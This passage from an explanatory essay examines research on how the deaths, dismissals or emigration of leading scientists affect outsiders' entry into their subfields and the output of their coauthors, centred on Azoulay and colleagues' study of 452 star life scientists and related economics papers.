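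The result for highly cited papers is much more robust. For papers in the top 5 per cent, the estimates after sudden deaths and after long illnesses are nearly the same, and both are statistically significant. The study's best-supported finding is therefore that non-collaborators published more of the highly cited work in a subfield after its star died.

Only about 2 per cent of non-collaborators' papers in these subfields were in the top 1 per cent by citations, however, so an increase of 38 per cent comes to about one additional paper per subfield every forty years, or around 70 a year across all 3,076 subfields. That could still matter a great deal if a few papers account for most of the progress in a subject. But citations measure attention, and a scientist who arrives from another field may bring readers from that field, which would raise the count even if the work were no better.

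### How much the estimate depends on the method

The appendix also gives several alternatives to the main estimate for non-collaborators. When the economists enlarged the subfields to an average of almost 900 articles, the rise was 12.7 per cent. It was 9.7 per cent when they left out stars who died of heart attacks, in case the stress of fending off rivals had contributed to their deaths. When they treated all of a star's subfields as one, it was 28.3 per cent. They describe the last result as very similar to the main one, although it is more than three times as large.

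When they kept only one randomly chosen control for each subfield instead of about ten, the rise shrank to 5 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They put this down to reduced precision, but significance was lost mainly because the coefficient fell by two fifths, from 0.082 to 0.049. The standard error rose only from 0.029 to 0.034. A different random draw might have given a higher estimate. All these estimates are positive, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size could plausibly be half or several times the headline figure.

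### Outsiders and what they wrote

To check whether the star's old rivals accounted for the rise among non-collaborators, the economists calculated what share of each author's earlier papers belonged to the star's subfields. Papers by established scientists who had never published there rose by 12 per cent, and papers by those with a small share of their work there rose by 10 per cent. Papers by scientists who had done a substantial part of their work there, the people most likely to have been direct competitors, did not rise.

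The outsiders were mostly experienced researchers from elsewhere, not the new generation Planck expected to take over. The estimate for scientists publishing their first paper is positive (about 8 per cent) but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and these first-time authors wrote only about 1 per cent of the papers.

The outsiders seem to have brought newer ideas from other subjects to questions the star had worked on. The number of their papers whose text closely resembled the star's original paper rose by 9.5 per cent, while the 2.8 per cent rise in more distant papers was not statistically significant. Papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by 13.7 per cent, but papers that cited at least some of it did not increase. The rise was also confined to papers with relatively recent references.

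The newcomers didn't shun the star's work, either. The number of papers citing none of it rose by 16.4 per cent, and the number citing it rose by 8.1 per cent. The second increase would be hard to explain if the newcomers had mainly wanted to escape the star's influence.

### Did the new papers overturn the star's results?

The economists looked for signs of upheaval using a disruption index. A paper's index is the average score of the later papers that cite it. Each later paper scores +1 if it cites none of the sources in the original paper's reference list and −1 if it cites at least one. A paper near +1 has displaced the work it built on, at least as a source to cite, while a paper at −1 is always cited together with some of that work, as part of a continuing line of research.

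The rise was concentrated in the middle of this scale, where it was roughly 13 to 17 per cent. There was no rise among the most disruptive or most consolidating papers. The economists conclude that new ideas came in without necessarily replacing old approaches, and they distinguish this from a paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense.

The index is an imperfect test of whether anyone proved the star wrong. A paper that refutes Herskowitz has to cite him, and later papers on the dispute will usually cite both sides, so a successful refutation could look like consolidation on the index. Azoulay told Undark, "We don't really know whether they are coming in and turning against the superstar." Finding out would require reading a sample of the papers and comparing their conclusions with the star's.

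### Did science as a whole gain?

Azoulay and colleagues report that non-collaborators did not increase their total output after a star's death. They infer that these scientists' new papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written on other subjects, which would mean the deaths changed the direction of research but not the amount.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the test covers only scientists who had already published in a star's subfields before the death. It leaves out the newcomers who wrote most of the extra papers. In the appendix, Azoulay and colleagues explain that newcomers would be in the sample only because the death had drawn them in, which would distort the comparison. That is a sound reason to exclude them, but it means nobody has measured what they gave up.

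Even for the scientists it covers, the test is too imprecise to show whether they dropped other work. The estimated change in their total number of papers is close to zero, with an interval from about −11 to +13 per cent. If someone devotes a tenth of her work to a star's subfield and increases that part by 8.6 per cent, her total output rises by less than 1 per cent, which this test could not detect. It is reasonable to think that scientists with limited time dropped something else, but that is an inference from how research works more than a finding.

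The economists call the effect on social welfare ambiguous and decline to draw policy conclusions. They point out that a dominant figure may be useful when a field is young, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on each other's results. The prospect of leading a field may also encourage scientists to take risks early in their careers. And most stars earned their position with work that benefited everyone. The study compares subfields whose star died, mostly late in a career, with subfields whose star lived on, so it can't show what a subfield would have been like if the star had never worked in it. The effect came mainly from stars who died at 60 or younger.

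Some of the newcomers later became stars themselves. In the appendix, papers by scientists who would go on to join the National Academies or become Howard Hughes investigators, a prestigious research appointment, rose by about 23 per cent after a star's death, compared with 7 per cent for scientists who never did. Part of this gap may exist because papers in the dead star's subfield helped the scientists who wrote them win these honours. Azoulay told MIT News that today's veterans had once faced an old guard too, and he called it "the circle of life". If he is right, a death opens a subfield until one of the newcomers becomes its next dominant figure.

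### Replication and reuse

Other researchers can check these results because the economists put their data in a public archive in December 2019, under the title *Replication data for: Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. Searches up to October 2026 found no independent replication, reanalysis or published critique, although one may exist. The central estimates therefore still come from one team, one way of defining subfields and one branch of science. The economists warn against applying them to physics that depends on expensive shared equipment, where insiders may control access, or to subjects in which people mostly work alone.

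*Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) reuses the 3,076 matched groups of subfields, with data up to 2019, to study whether the limited spread of an idea predicts a later collapse in the attention it receives. It includes the death of a star only as a control variable, to separate the effect of the deaths from the effect being studied, so it is not a second test of the 2019 result. Agreement between the two would also mean little because they share the same deaths and subfields.

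Someone could usefully repeat the analysis with one control per subfield a thousand times on the existing data, choosing the controls at random each time, to see how often the rise among non-collaborators is near 5 per cent and how often it is near 8.6. Doing the same for the 185 sudden deaths would show whether the increase in highly cited papers also depends on which living stars are used for comparison.

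## What keeps outsiders away before and after a death

Outsiders published more in a subfield after its star died, and Azoulay and colleagues looked for what had kept them away earlier. A star might block newcomers by controlling grants and journals, or deter them just by being present. A subfield might also stay hard to enter after the star's death, for example because a close-knit group of former coauthors has influence over grants and journals.

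The economists tested most of these explanations with median splits. For funding, they divided the subfields by whether their stars had received more or less grant money than the median, then estimated the effect of a death in each half. Although the timing of a death may be close to random, a star's funding is not. Well-funded stars may have worked on diseases for which money was plentiful, which would also have made it easier for outsiders to get grants there. The economists therefore treat differences between the halves only as correlations.

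### Few stars held formal power

Direct gatekeeping explains very little. In the five years before they died, only 3 of the 452 stars sat on the NIH panels that score grant applications, and another 3 edited journals. Leaving these six out hardly changes the results.

The count of editors may be somewhat low because the economists had no complete records of editorial boards. They checked 50 randomly chosen stars who had never written an editorial and found that one had edited a journal. At that rate, the 452 stars would include eight or nine more editors, still far too few to produce an average effect across 3,076 subfields.

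More importantly, this test misses the ways a star can block people without holding any post. Journals send papers to anonymous referees, and universities ask leading scientists for letters about job candidates. The test can't distinguish an outsider whose paper the star rejected as a referee from one who never tried to enter the field. The evidence rules out control through official positions, but not informal control.

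### Outsiders came after the loss of well-funded stars

Azoulay and colleagues instead favor the explanation that outsiders stay away because they don't expect to gain much by challenging a dominant scientist. If so, papers by non-collaborators should increase more after the death of a more eminent star, and they did on all four measures of eminence.

| Measure of eminence | Rise in less eminent half | Rise in more eminent half | Gap in standard errors |
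|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | +6.1% | +12.3% | 0.9 |
| Citations | +3.7% | +13.3% | 1.5 |
| NIH funding | +1.4% | +17.6% | 2.3 |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | +6.5% | +13.1% | 1.1 |

In the economists' own units, the coefficients are 0.036 and 0.125 for citations, and 0.014 and 0.162 for funding. The last column is a rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating the two halves as independent. Only the funding gap passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is about 2 standard errors.

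The star's share of the subfield's papers is the most direct measure of dominance in that particular subfield. By contrast, the subfield's share of the star's papers made almost no difference. According to the appendix, the rise was 6.1 per cent where the subfield was a small part of the star's work and 7.1 per cent where it was a large part. Outsiders seem to have responded to how much of the subfield's work was the star's, whether or not the subfield was the star's main interest.

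The results for the most honoured scientists don't support the idea that a star's fame keeps outsiders away. In their appendix, Azoulay and colleagues look separately at members of the National Academies and Howard Hughes investigators, a group that includes the Nobel laureates. Non-collaborators' papers rose by only 3.3 per cent after these stars died, compared with 8.6 per cent for all stars. If fame deterred outsiders, this group should have shown one of the largest effects. The interval around the 3.3 per cent estimate runs from about −7 to +14 per cent, so a large effect is still possible.

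### Barriers that can outlive the star

The economists next asked why some subfields attracted fewer newcomers than others after an eminent star died. They studied only stars with above-median citations, because little changed after the others died, and compared subfields on six measures.

Three of the measures describe how closed a subfield is:

- **Similarity of topic** is the text-similarity score of the 25th closest article to the star's paper. A high score means that many articles deal with nearly the same question.
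- **Self-reference** is the share of references in the subfield's recent articles that point to other articles in the same subfield.
- **Cliquishness** is how often two scientists who have both published with a third have also published with each other.

The other three describe the power of the star's collaborators: how many editorials they had written (a stand-in for editing journals), how many of them had sat on NIH panels, and what share of the subfield's NIH funding they held. The appendix repeats the comparison for less-cited stars.

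| Measure | Highly cited stars: low | Highly cited stars: high | Less cited stars: low | Less cited stars: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of topic | +22.4% | +6.9% | +4.5% | +2.4% |
| Self-reference | +17.5% | +10.1% | −2.1% | +13.7% |
| Cliquishness | +13.8% | +6.6% | −1.8% | +5.3% |
| Collaborators' editorials | +15.8% | +9.0% | −4.0% | +7.5% |
| Collaborators on NIH panels | +14.3% | −7.5% | −0.3% | +16.1% |
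| Collaborators' share of funding | +19.0% | +8.8% | +2.9% | +5.7% |

All six comparisons among highly cited stars go the way the economists expected. Non-collaborators' papers rose by 22.4 per cent in loosely defined subfields and 6.9 per cent in tightly defined ones (coefficients of 0.202 and 0.067). Where the star's collaborators sat on NIH panels, the coefficient is −0.078, but its standard error is 0.095, so the true figure could be anywhere from a fall of 23 per cent to a rise of 11 per cent. This estimate comes from only 9 per cent of the subfields, presumably because most stars had no collaborator on a panel.

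Most of these gaps could be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues say that none of the three gaps for closed subfields is statistically significant. By the same rough calculation as before, the gaps for similarity of topic (2.2 standard errors) and NIH panels (2.0) would just count as significant, while the other four range from 0.8 to 1.3. But the economists made ten comparisons, including the four for eminence, and none of the ten reaches the stricter threshold of about 2.8 needed to guard against chance results across that many.

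The results for less cited stars are a more serious problem. Five of the six comparisons reverse, meaning more papers came into the subfields that should have been harder to enter. For self-reference, the reversed gap is 2.3 standard errors, wider than any of the six gaps among highly cited stars. If few outsiders want to enter after a less eminent star dies, barriers would make little difference, which would explain gaps close to zero but not reversed ones. The idea that collaborators keep outsiders away after a star's death is therefore reasonable but weakly supported.

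The measure of cliquishness also partly reflects the size of research teams. Every group of three coauthors on a paper counts as a closed triangle, so a paper with six authors adds 20 triangles. A subfield where the work requires large teams will therefore look cliquish even if it is open to outsiders.

A tightly defined subfield can be hard to enter even if nobody guards it. Duede and Evans (2021), in *The Social Abduction of Science*, argue that insiders are the most likely to notice when a result violates a theory, but the least likely to know the ideas from elsewhere that would explain it. Their example is Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays in 1895 when a screen lit up near his cathode-ray tube. Anybody could have seen the glow, but Röntgen recognised it as a puzzle because he knew that magnets deflect cathode rays and shielding stops them, and neither had its usual effect here. An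 outsider who lacks such knowledge may have the solution to a subfield's problem and not know that the problem exists. On this account, newcomers need insiders to talk to, so the loss of a star and the retreat of the star's collaborators might even make entry harder.

### Younger stars and slowing subfields

In their appendix, Azoulay and colleagues report that non-collaborators' papers rose by 11.4 per cent after the deaths of stars younger than 61, but by only 0.9 per cent after the deaths of older stars. The familiar reading of Planck, that elderly leaders hold their fields back, would predict the opposite. The gap is 1.7 standard errors, which is only moderate evidence that the deaths of younger stars mattered more, and no evidence that the deaths of older stars did.

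Eminence does not explain the age pattern. Older stars had published more and received more funding, and both were associated with a larger rise after a death, so eminence should have made the effect of older stars' deaths look bigger.

One possible explanation is that outsiders consider how long a star is likely to stay. A star who dies at 48 might otherwise have led the subfield for another twenty years. If the star is 72, outsiders can wait for retirement or move in before then. The comparison subfields might also be responsible. The economists matched stars by age, so a star who died at 72 was compared with living stars of about the same age, some of whom may have retired within a few years. If they did, their subfields also lost a leader, which would shrink the difference between the two groups, and an older star's departure could matter more than the estimate suggests.

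How long the star had been in the subfield made little difference. The rise was 9.6 per cent for stars who had published there for more than seven years and 6.3 per cent for more recent arrivals, a gap well within the margin of error.

The rise was larger in subfields that had been slowing down, although this difference isn't statistically significant either. The economists called a subfield "hot" if a large share of its articles up to the star's death had appeared in the five years before the death. Non-collaborators' papers rose by 13.9 per cent in the colder half of subfields and 6.8 per cent in the hotter half. A low share of recent articles can also simply mean that a subfield is old, and stars had usually worked in the colder subfields for longer.

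In the main text, Azoulay and colleagues describe the stars in the most affected subfields as presiding over an empire that was losing momentum. This could give the impression that the stars' own work had gone stale, but the appendix points the other way. For highly cited stars, the economists compared how recent the ideas in the star's papers were with how recent they were in everyone else's papers in the same subfield. They used three measures, and the rise after a death was larger on all of them where the star had been ahead:

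| How recent the star's ideas were, judged by | Star behind colleagues | Star ahead of colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the works cited | +12.4% | +16.6% |
| Age of subject headings | +6.5% | +21.2% |
| Age of pairs of subject headings | +9.9% | +18.2% |

A subfield that opened up after a death was therefore more likely to be a slowing one whose leader had died before 61 than one in which an old scientist defended an outdated theory. At least among the highly cited stars, these leaders were typically still using newer ideas than the people around them.

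This fits poorly with the economists' view that stars keep their power longer than is best for science. Their evidence is that living stars' output rises and then falls over their careers, and that their output of highly cited papers peaks earlier. But if declining stars were the main obstacle, the effect should have come from older stars and those who had fallen behind. It came mostly from younger stars and those who had kept up.

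### Associates promote a dead scientist's work

Collaborators can also keep a star's influence alive by promoting the star's papers. In *Death of the Salesman, But Not the Sales Force*, Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan (2018) asked whether scientists cite a paper more or less after its author dies. The death removes the paper's "salesman", who has the most reason to promote it, but may prompt the "sales force" of friends, former students and colleagues to promote it instead. Since a published paper doesn't change, any effect of the death on its citations must come from a change in how people treat it.

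The working paper, revised in 2019, covers 720 elite life scientists who died between 1969 and 2003 while still active. They come from much the same pool as the 452 stars, so the two studies are not independent. The working paper compares 27,147 papers on which one of these scientists was the last author with 454,599 papers by living scientists, chosen in much the same way as in the study of the 452 stars. For example, it pairs one of Ira Herskowitz's papers with a paper on cell signalling by Gerald Crabtree of Stanford. By the end of 2002, just before Herskowitz died, other scientists had cited his paper 218 times and Crabtree's 214 times.

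After a scientist died, their papers received 7.4 per cent more citations than they would have if they had followed the path of the living scientists' papers. Citations to almost all papers eventually decline, so in most cases this means they declined more slowly. The difference was clearest in the first three or four years and then shrank, though it lasted longer for younger scientists. The comparison excludes self-citations, so it isn't distorted by the end of the scientist's own publishing.

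After a scientist died, citations to the least cited tenth of their papers rose by 91 per cent and citations to the most cited tenth by more than 17 per cent, while the middle half gained nothing. The least cited papers had very few citations before the death, but the 91 per cent rise suggests that other scientists had overlooked some useful papers and found them only because the author had died.

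Scientists with many coauthors gained the most, which fits the idea that coauthors act as a sales force. The gain was also about twice as large for scientists who had rarely cited their own work in unrelated papers, a sign of modesty, but that difference could be due to chance. Age mattered only slightly. Younger scientists gained more than older ones when the death was sudden, and less when it was expected.

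To find out whether associates were responsible, Azoulay and colleagues searched PubMed for obituaries, retrospectives and other articles celebrating a scientist's career. From one year before the death to four years after it, 49 per cent of the dead scientists received at least one such tribute, compared with 6 per cent of the living scientists over the equivalent period. Most of the people who wrote about the dead were former coauthors or students, or worked in the same subfield or institution. But the additional citations came from a much wider group, with little sign that they came mainly from people close to the scientist.

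When the authors took these tributes into account, the estimated effect of death on citations fell by about 40 per cent. They call this result suggestive, because scientists who inspire many tributes may differ in other ways. For example, a biologist whose last papers opened up a popular topic would probably have received more tributes and more citations, even if nobody read the tributes.

Promoting a dead star's work doesn't necessarily keep outsiders away. An obituary that describes the questions a scientist left open could even attract them. Nobody has tested whether outsiders are more or less likely to enter a subfield after its star has received many tributes, although the data for both studies cover many of the same people.

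The citation results help narrow down what outsiders had been avoiding. If the star's reputation alone had kept them away, it should have continued to do so, because the star's papers received more attention after the death than similar papers by living scientists. The death did, however, stop the star from reviewing, criticising, applying for grants and publishing the next result.

### Fear of the star or a crowded subfield?

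Outsiders may have had a simpler reason to stay away. A leading laboratory has trained staff, equipment and a head start, so an outsider who takes up the same question will probably finish second. It makes sense to work on something else until the laboratory closes. On this reading, outsiders enter after the star's death because there is less competition, not because they had feared the star or expected unfair treatment.

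Whether the outsiders' absence did any harm depends on which of these readings is right. If they stayed away out of fear, science lost good papers they could have written while the star was alive. But if they stayed away because the star was already doing the work well, they were probably more useful elsewhere, and the death was simply a loss.

Several results fit the crowding explanation at least as well as the fear explanation. Funding, which pays for staff and equipment, distinguished subfields with larger effects from those with smaller ones better than any other measure of eminence. Honours, which bring prestige, were not associated with a larger effect. Fewer papers entered subfields that the economists themselves describe as crowded neighbourhoods, where many articles already dealt with nearly the same question.

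The rise in highly cited papers doesn't settle the matter either, because the economists left the star's own papers out of their counts. Suppose a star would have published an important result in 1995 but died in 1993, and an outsider published it in 1996 instead. The count of highly cited papers by non-collaborators would go up by one, even though the subfield only got the same result a year later.

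But crowding does not easily explain why outsiders, rather than the star's direct competitors, wrote the additional papers. The competitors already had the skills and equipment to take over the unfinished projects, so they should have been the first to fill the gap, yet their output did not rise. Even if they were already working at full capacity, it is odd that none of them shifted effort towards the star's questions. The larger rise in slowing subfields is also a little surprising, since the risk of finishing second should be greatest where research is moving fast. But a single death makes less difference in a busy subfield, so this result fits both explanations.

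The evidence supports a modest version of the dominance claim, that outsiders expected to gain less from entering a subfield while a productive, well-funded star was active in it. It doesn't show that they expected hostility. Azoulay and colleagues infer deterrence from who published what and when, and did not ask newcomers why they had waited.

Stars who change topics could help separate the two explanations. A star who moves from yeast to cancer stops competing for discoveries about yeast but can still referee yeast papers and criticise newcomers at conferences. If outsiders enter the abandoned subfield about as often as they do after a death, crowding is the better explanation. If they stay away, the result is harder to interpret, because the subfield may have run out of good questions before the star left.

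## Coauthors and departments that lost leading scientists

After a star died, collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the star's subfields. They probably both did less research and moved to other subjects. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) found that the total output of dead stars' coauthors, across all subjects, fell by only 5 to 8 per cent.

### A lasting loss for coauthors

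The economists studied 112 stars who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57, and 5,267 of their coauthors at US medical schools. They matched almost every coauthor to a control with a similar career and publication record who had worked with a star who was still alive. They used data from 1975 to 2006 and gave more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. By this measure, coauthors' output fell 8.2 per cent relative to the controls, or 5.3 per cent excluding papers written with the star. The loss took three or four years to become statistically significant, and they found no sign of recovery afterwards.

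The size of the estimated decline depends on which stars are in the sample. A 2007 draft reported a decline of 8 to 18 per cent based on 137 stars, and a December 2008 draft reported 5 to 10 per cent based on 161. The published figures are more reliable because they come only from sudden deaths.

Unfinished joint projects can't explain most of the loss. The typical coauthor had written one paper with the star, and the last joint paper was on average nine years old when the star died. Coauthors who had written ten or more papers with the star lost slightly more than those who had written one or two, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

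Coauthors might also have lost a patron who helped them get grants. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang found no larger loss where the star had sat on an NIH review panel, but this is a weak test because only about five of the 112 stars had done so in their last five years. The result for former trainees is more informative. They should have suffered most from losing a patron, yet if anything they lost less than other coauthors.

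The economists think that coauthors mainly lost a source of ideas. They measured how much the subject headings of each coauthor's papers overlapped with the star's. Output fell by about 17 per cent among the quarter of coauthors with the most overlap and by 6 or 7 per cent among the rest. (The paper's text gives 12.2 per cent for the first group, but its coefficients imply the larger total.) Output also fell more among coauthors of the most cited stars, by about 11 per cent compared with 3 per cent for the others. Both differences are at the edge of statistical significance. The star's grant funding made little difference, although in the later study of 452 deaths it was the best predictor of how many papers non-collaborators added. Perhaps funding mattered more to potential competitors than to coauthors, who depended more on the star's ideas.

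*Superstar Extinction* ends by suggesting that another group of researchers might expand as the star's own circle shrinks. The study of the 452 deaths later tested this idea.

### Help and connections

A productive scientist may help colleagues very little. *Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl, 2012) measured helpfulness separately from productivity by counting how often authors thanked a scientist in the acknowledgments of *The Journal of Immunology*. Scientists counted as helpful if they had ever been in the top 20 per cent by acknowledgments in a year, and as highly productive if they had ever been in the top 5 per cent in a year both by citations and by papers weighted by journal prominence.

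His sample contains 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008, each matched with a similar immunologist who had not died. Together they had 18,999 pairings with coauthors. The table shows how the coauthors' weighted output changed, excluding papers written with the scientist who died. The third column compares each loss with the loss after an ordinary scientist's death, and the last column estimates each group separately.

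| Scientist who died | Deaths | Compared with ordinary scientists | Estimated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and highly productive | 35 | −16% | −20% |
| Helpful, average productivity | 28 | −14% | −10% |
| Highly productive, not especially helpful | 17 | +8% | +12% |
| Neither | 69 | (baseline) | −3% |

The 8 per cent gain for coauthors of productive but less helpful scientists is not statistically significant. Coauthors of helpful scientists did not publish significantly fewer papers than coauthors of ordinary scientists who died, so the additional loss was in quality. Coauthors lost most when the scientist had often been thanked for advice and criticism, somewhat less when thanked for materials such as antibodies, and little or nothing when thanked for technical assistance.

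These results are less certain than they look. Oettl calculated his margins of error as though each pair of coauthors were independent, but people who had worked with the same immunologist may all have been affected by the closure of one laboratory. This matters most for the 17 productive but less helpful scientists, because two or three unusual laboratories could account for the apparent gain. He also couldn't reliably separate sudden deaths from expected ones. Authors may thank powerful colleagues out of deference, so some of what he counts as helpfulness may actually be status.

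Stars can also help their coauthors through the people they know. *Stars and Brokers* (Mohnen, 2022) measured how much each coauthor depended on the star for access to other medical scientists. If a star has worked with 30 people, a coauthor who already knows 28 of them depends on the star very little, while one who knows none could lose touch with the whole group. After the star's death, an increase of one standard deviation in this dependence was associated with 10 per cent fewer papers a year by the coauthor. Mohnen attributes much of this difference to the loss of knowledge from scientists further away in the network.

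Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang had tested a similar idea and found no clear effect, but they measured how central the star was among all elite scientists. A coauthor with many other contacts may be able to replace even a very central star. Mohnen's measure is specific to each pair of star and coauthor, so it better reflects what the individual coauthor stood to lose.

### Losing an ordinary collaborator

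The death of a collaborator can harm an inventor even if the collaborator was not a star. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) linked US patent and tax records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger and had applied for an average of only 2.5 patents. They matched each one with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents, then compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of the matched inventors.

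Eight years after the death, the survivors earned 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down by 15 per cent. The economists did not find harm to inventors at the same firm who had never patented with the deceased, or to inventors connected to the deceased only through someone else. The loss was greatest for people who had worked closely with the deceased, and much smaller when the economists left out patents they had produced together.

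That last result differs from the one for the stars' coauthors, where nearly two thirds of the loss remained when joint papers were excluded. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that inventors learn how to work with a particular partner over several projects and have to start again when the partner dies. A life scientist who wrote one paper with a star nine years ago has no such partnership to lose. So the two studies seem to describe different kinds of loss, and only the one on stars' coauthors provides much evidence about the influence of leading scientists.

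### Coauthors with close expertise

Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, asked whether the loss depends on how similar the coauthor's expertise was to the star's. They studied 9,006 coauthors of 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008. Some had worked with more than one of the 63, so there are 9,263 pairs of coauthor and star. The publication data run from 1980 to 2013.

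Si and Wang measured the distance between a star and a coauthor by comparing the journals they published in. The distance between two journals ranges from 0, when they cite the same journals in the same proportions, to 1, when they cite no journals in common. Si and Wang paired each of the star's papers with each of the coauthor's, leaving out joint work, and averaged the distances between the journals. For example, if the star published only in journal A, the coauthor published half in A and half in B, and the two journals are 0.6 apart, the distance between the scientists is 0.3.

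They divided the pairs into the closest 40 per cent, the most distant 15 per cent and a middle group. After the death, the middle group's output of papers barely changed. Relative to that group, the other two changed as follows:

| Coauthors' papers | Close expertise | Distant expertise |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | −11.1% | −13.5% |
| Weighted by journal | −18.3% | no clear difference |
| Above the median by citations | −13.3% | −9.8% |
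| Top 15 per cent by citations | −10.6% | no clear difference |

Only coauthors with close expertise lost quality, and the loss persisted. Coauthors at both ends of the scale published fewer papers. Si and Wang explain this with a formula in which the loss at distance d is

loss = a(1 − d)^α + b·d^β

The first term stands for knowledge the star passed on, which is most useful to people in the same specialty. The second stands for skills the coauthor lacked, which matter most when the two specialties are far apart. Both exponents are greater than 1. With a = 0.6, b = 0.4 and both exponents equal to 2, the loss is 0.6 for identical expertise (a distance of 0), falls to 0.24 at a distance of 0.6 and rises to 0.4 at a distance of 1. If b is close to zero, as Si and Wang assume for high-quality work, the loss shrinks with distance.

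The evidence is stronger for the quality result than for the U-shaped loss in quantity. The quality result also appears when distance is measured on a continuous scale, and it agrees with the earlier finding about coauthors who shared the star's topics. The U shape appears across groups whose boundaries Si and Wang chose after plotting the results, although they report that other boundaries give similar answers. A formal test for the U shape did not rule out a steady trend (p = 0.16).

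The study also has no control group of scientists whose coauthors all survived, so it is better at comparing coauthors with each other than at measuring the total loss. The way the researchers found the 63 stars may also exaggerate how much coauthors depended on them. They searched for people whose output had dropped from more than 20 papers a year to fewer than three within two years, then used obituaries and similar records to confirm the deaths. A star whose coauthors kept finishing joint papers for several years would not have met this condition.

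### Scientists who were dismissed or emigrated

Death ends a scientist's research and personal contacts at the same time. Scientists who are expelled or emigrate can keep publishing elsewhere, so their former colleagues no longer work alongside them but can still read their new work.

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome civil servants, including university professors. Some departments lost many of their best scientists, while others lost none. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences in three studies. In *Quality Matters* (2010), he found that doctoral students in mathematics departments that had lost distinguished professors were less likely to publish their dissertations in leading journals or to become full professors.

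Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) compared established physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany. Si and Wang list this study among those that found a decline, but Oettl reports that Waldinger found no effect on the output of people in the same department, or even in the same specialty within it. Jaravel and colleagues also describe his research as finding no wider effects within universities, which matches their own result for inventors at the same firm.

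Yet the departments that lost scientists produced less for decades. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the dismissals with the damage that Allied bombing did to university buildings, from which departments recovered fairly quickly.

Training and recruitment could explain how a department can decline for so long when its remaining members are as productive as before. A department that loses its leading mathematician trains weaker students and may find it harder to attract a good successor. The evidence on recruitment comes from departments that gained a star. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl found in *Why Stars Matter* that hiring a star did not raise the overall output of the people already there. Output rose among colleagues in related areas but fell among those in unrelated areas. The department benefited mainly by hiring better people afterwards, especially at mid-ranked universities.

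German universities in the 1930s are an extreme case, because a department could lose several leading scientists at once, and those who stayed worked under a dictatorship and then through a war. Some colleagues may also have benefited from being promoted to the vacant posts, which would hide any harm from losing the scientists' ideas or advice.

A more recent case is the emigration of mathematicians after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), George Borjas and Kirk Doran looked separately at mathematicians who had lost coauthors, colleagues at the same institution, or people working on the same topics. Jaravel and colleagues cite the study as evidence that direct collaborators matter. Since the emigrants were still alive and often still publishing, their former coauthors must have lost something they could not get from reading the emigrants' papers.

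### Émigrés who attracted newcomers

Outsiders entered subfields after a star's death, but the arrival of some scientists expelled from Germany seems to have drawn newcomers into their fields in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, 2014) compared American patents in the research fields of émigré chemists with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting increased more in the émigrés' fields, mainly because inventors new to those fields started working in them.

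One study found that leading scientists attracted newcomers, and the other found that they kept newcomers out. Both can be true because a star's death does not simply undo the effects of the star's arrival. The émigrés brought methods and knowledge that few Americans had, which gave people a reason to enter the field. When an established American star died, the star's methods were already in print and former students still knew how to use them, so outsiders could draw on both without having to compete with the star. The same person could therefore attract newcomers on arrival and deter them twenty years later.

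The émigrés also had less power than the 452 stars. A refugee chemist in 1935 was unlikely to have a large laboratory or decades of American grants, and the deterrent effect was clearest for the stars with the most funding.

Another difference is how easily each field could take on more people. American chemical firms could hire more inventors if a new field looked profitable, but academic posts and grants are harder to add. The arrival of Soviet mathematicians supports this explanation. In an earlier study, *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians published less if their research overlapped heavily with that of the Soviets. The newcomers were highly skilled in both cases, but the mathematicians competed with Americans for a limited number of jobs and journal pages.

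These explanations are plausible, but the studies can't show which one matters most because they cover different subjects and periods, and some count patents while others count papers. It would help to follow the émigrés' fields past the émigrés' deaths. If chemists who attracted newcomers in the 1930s were keeping them out by the 1950s, new inventors should have entered faster after those chemists died. If entry slowed instead, the difference would have more to do with chemistry or industry than with the stage of a scientist's career.

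### Retirement

None of these studies isolates retirement, which is how most scientists leave their field. Si and Wang removed retirees from their sample, along with people who had left research for other work. Retirement is hard to study because scientists often choose when to retire. Many also keep writing, refereeing papers and advising former students, so they may not be absent at all.

Compulsory retirement avoids part of this problem because professors don't choose its timing. Until the end of 1993, American universities could force tenured professors to retire at 70. Orley Ashenfelter and David Card (2002), in *Did the Elimination of Mandatory Retirement Affect Faculty Retirement?*, found that professors became much less likely to retire at 70 and 71 after the rule ended. This shows that many of those forced to retire would have stayed if allowed, but not whether their staying would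 have kept outsiders away.

Researchers could find out with the method used in the study of the 452 stars. They would compare the subfields of stars who turned 70 in the years just before the change with those of stars who turned 70 just after it. If a star's presence deters outsiders, more outsiders should have entered the first group. The effect may be too small to detect, though, because non-collaborators' output barely changed after the deaths of older stars.

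## Publication records: ageing scientists, slow turnover and the switch to deep learning

Deaths and dismissals are rare. Most scientists stay in their field for decades, and publication databases record what they write and cite. These records can show whether scientists keep up less with new work as they age, and whether a field's most cited papers remain the most cited for reasons unrelated to anyone's age. By following machine learning researchers through the rise of deep learning, one study comes close to showing whether established scientists adopted the new methods or were replaced by others.

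### Older scientists cite older papers

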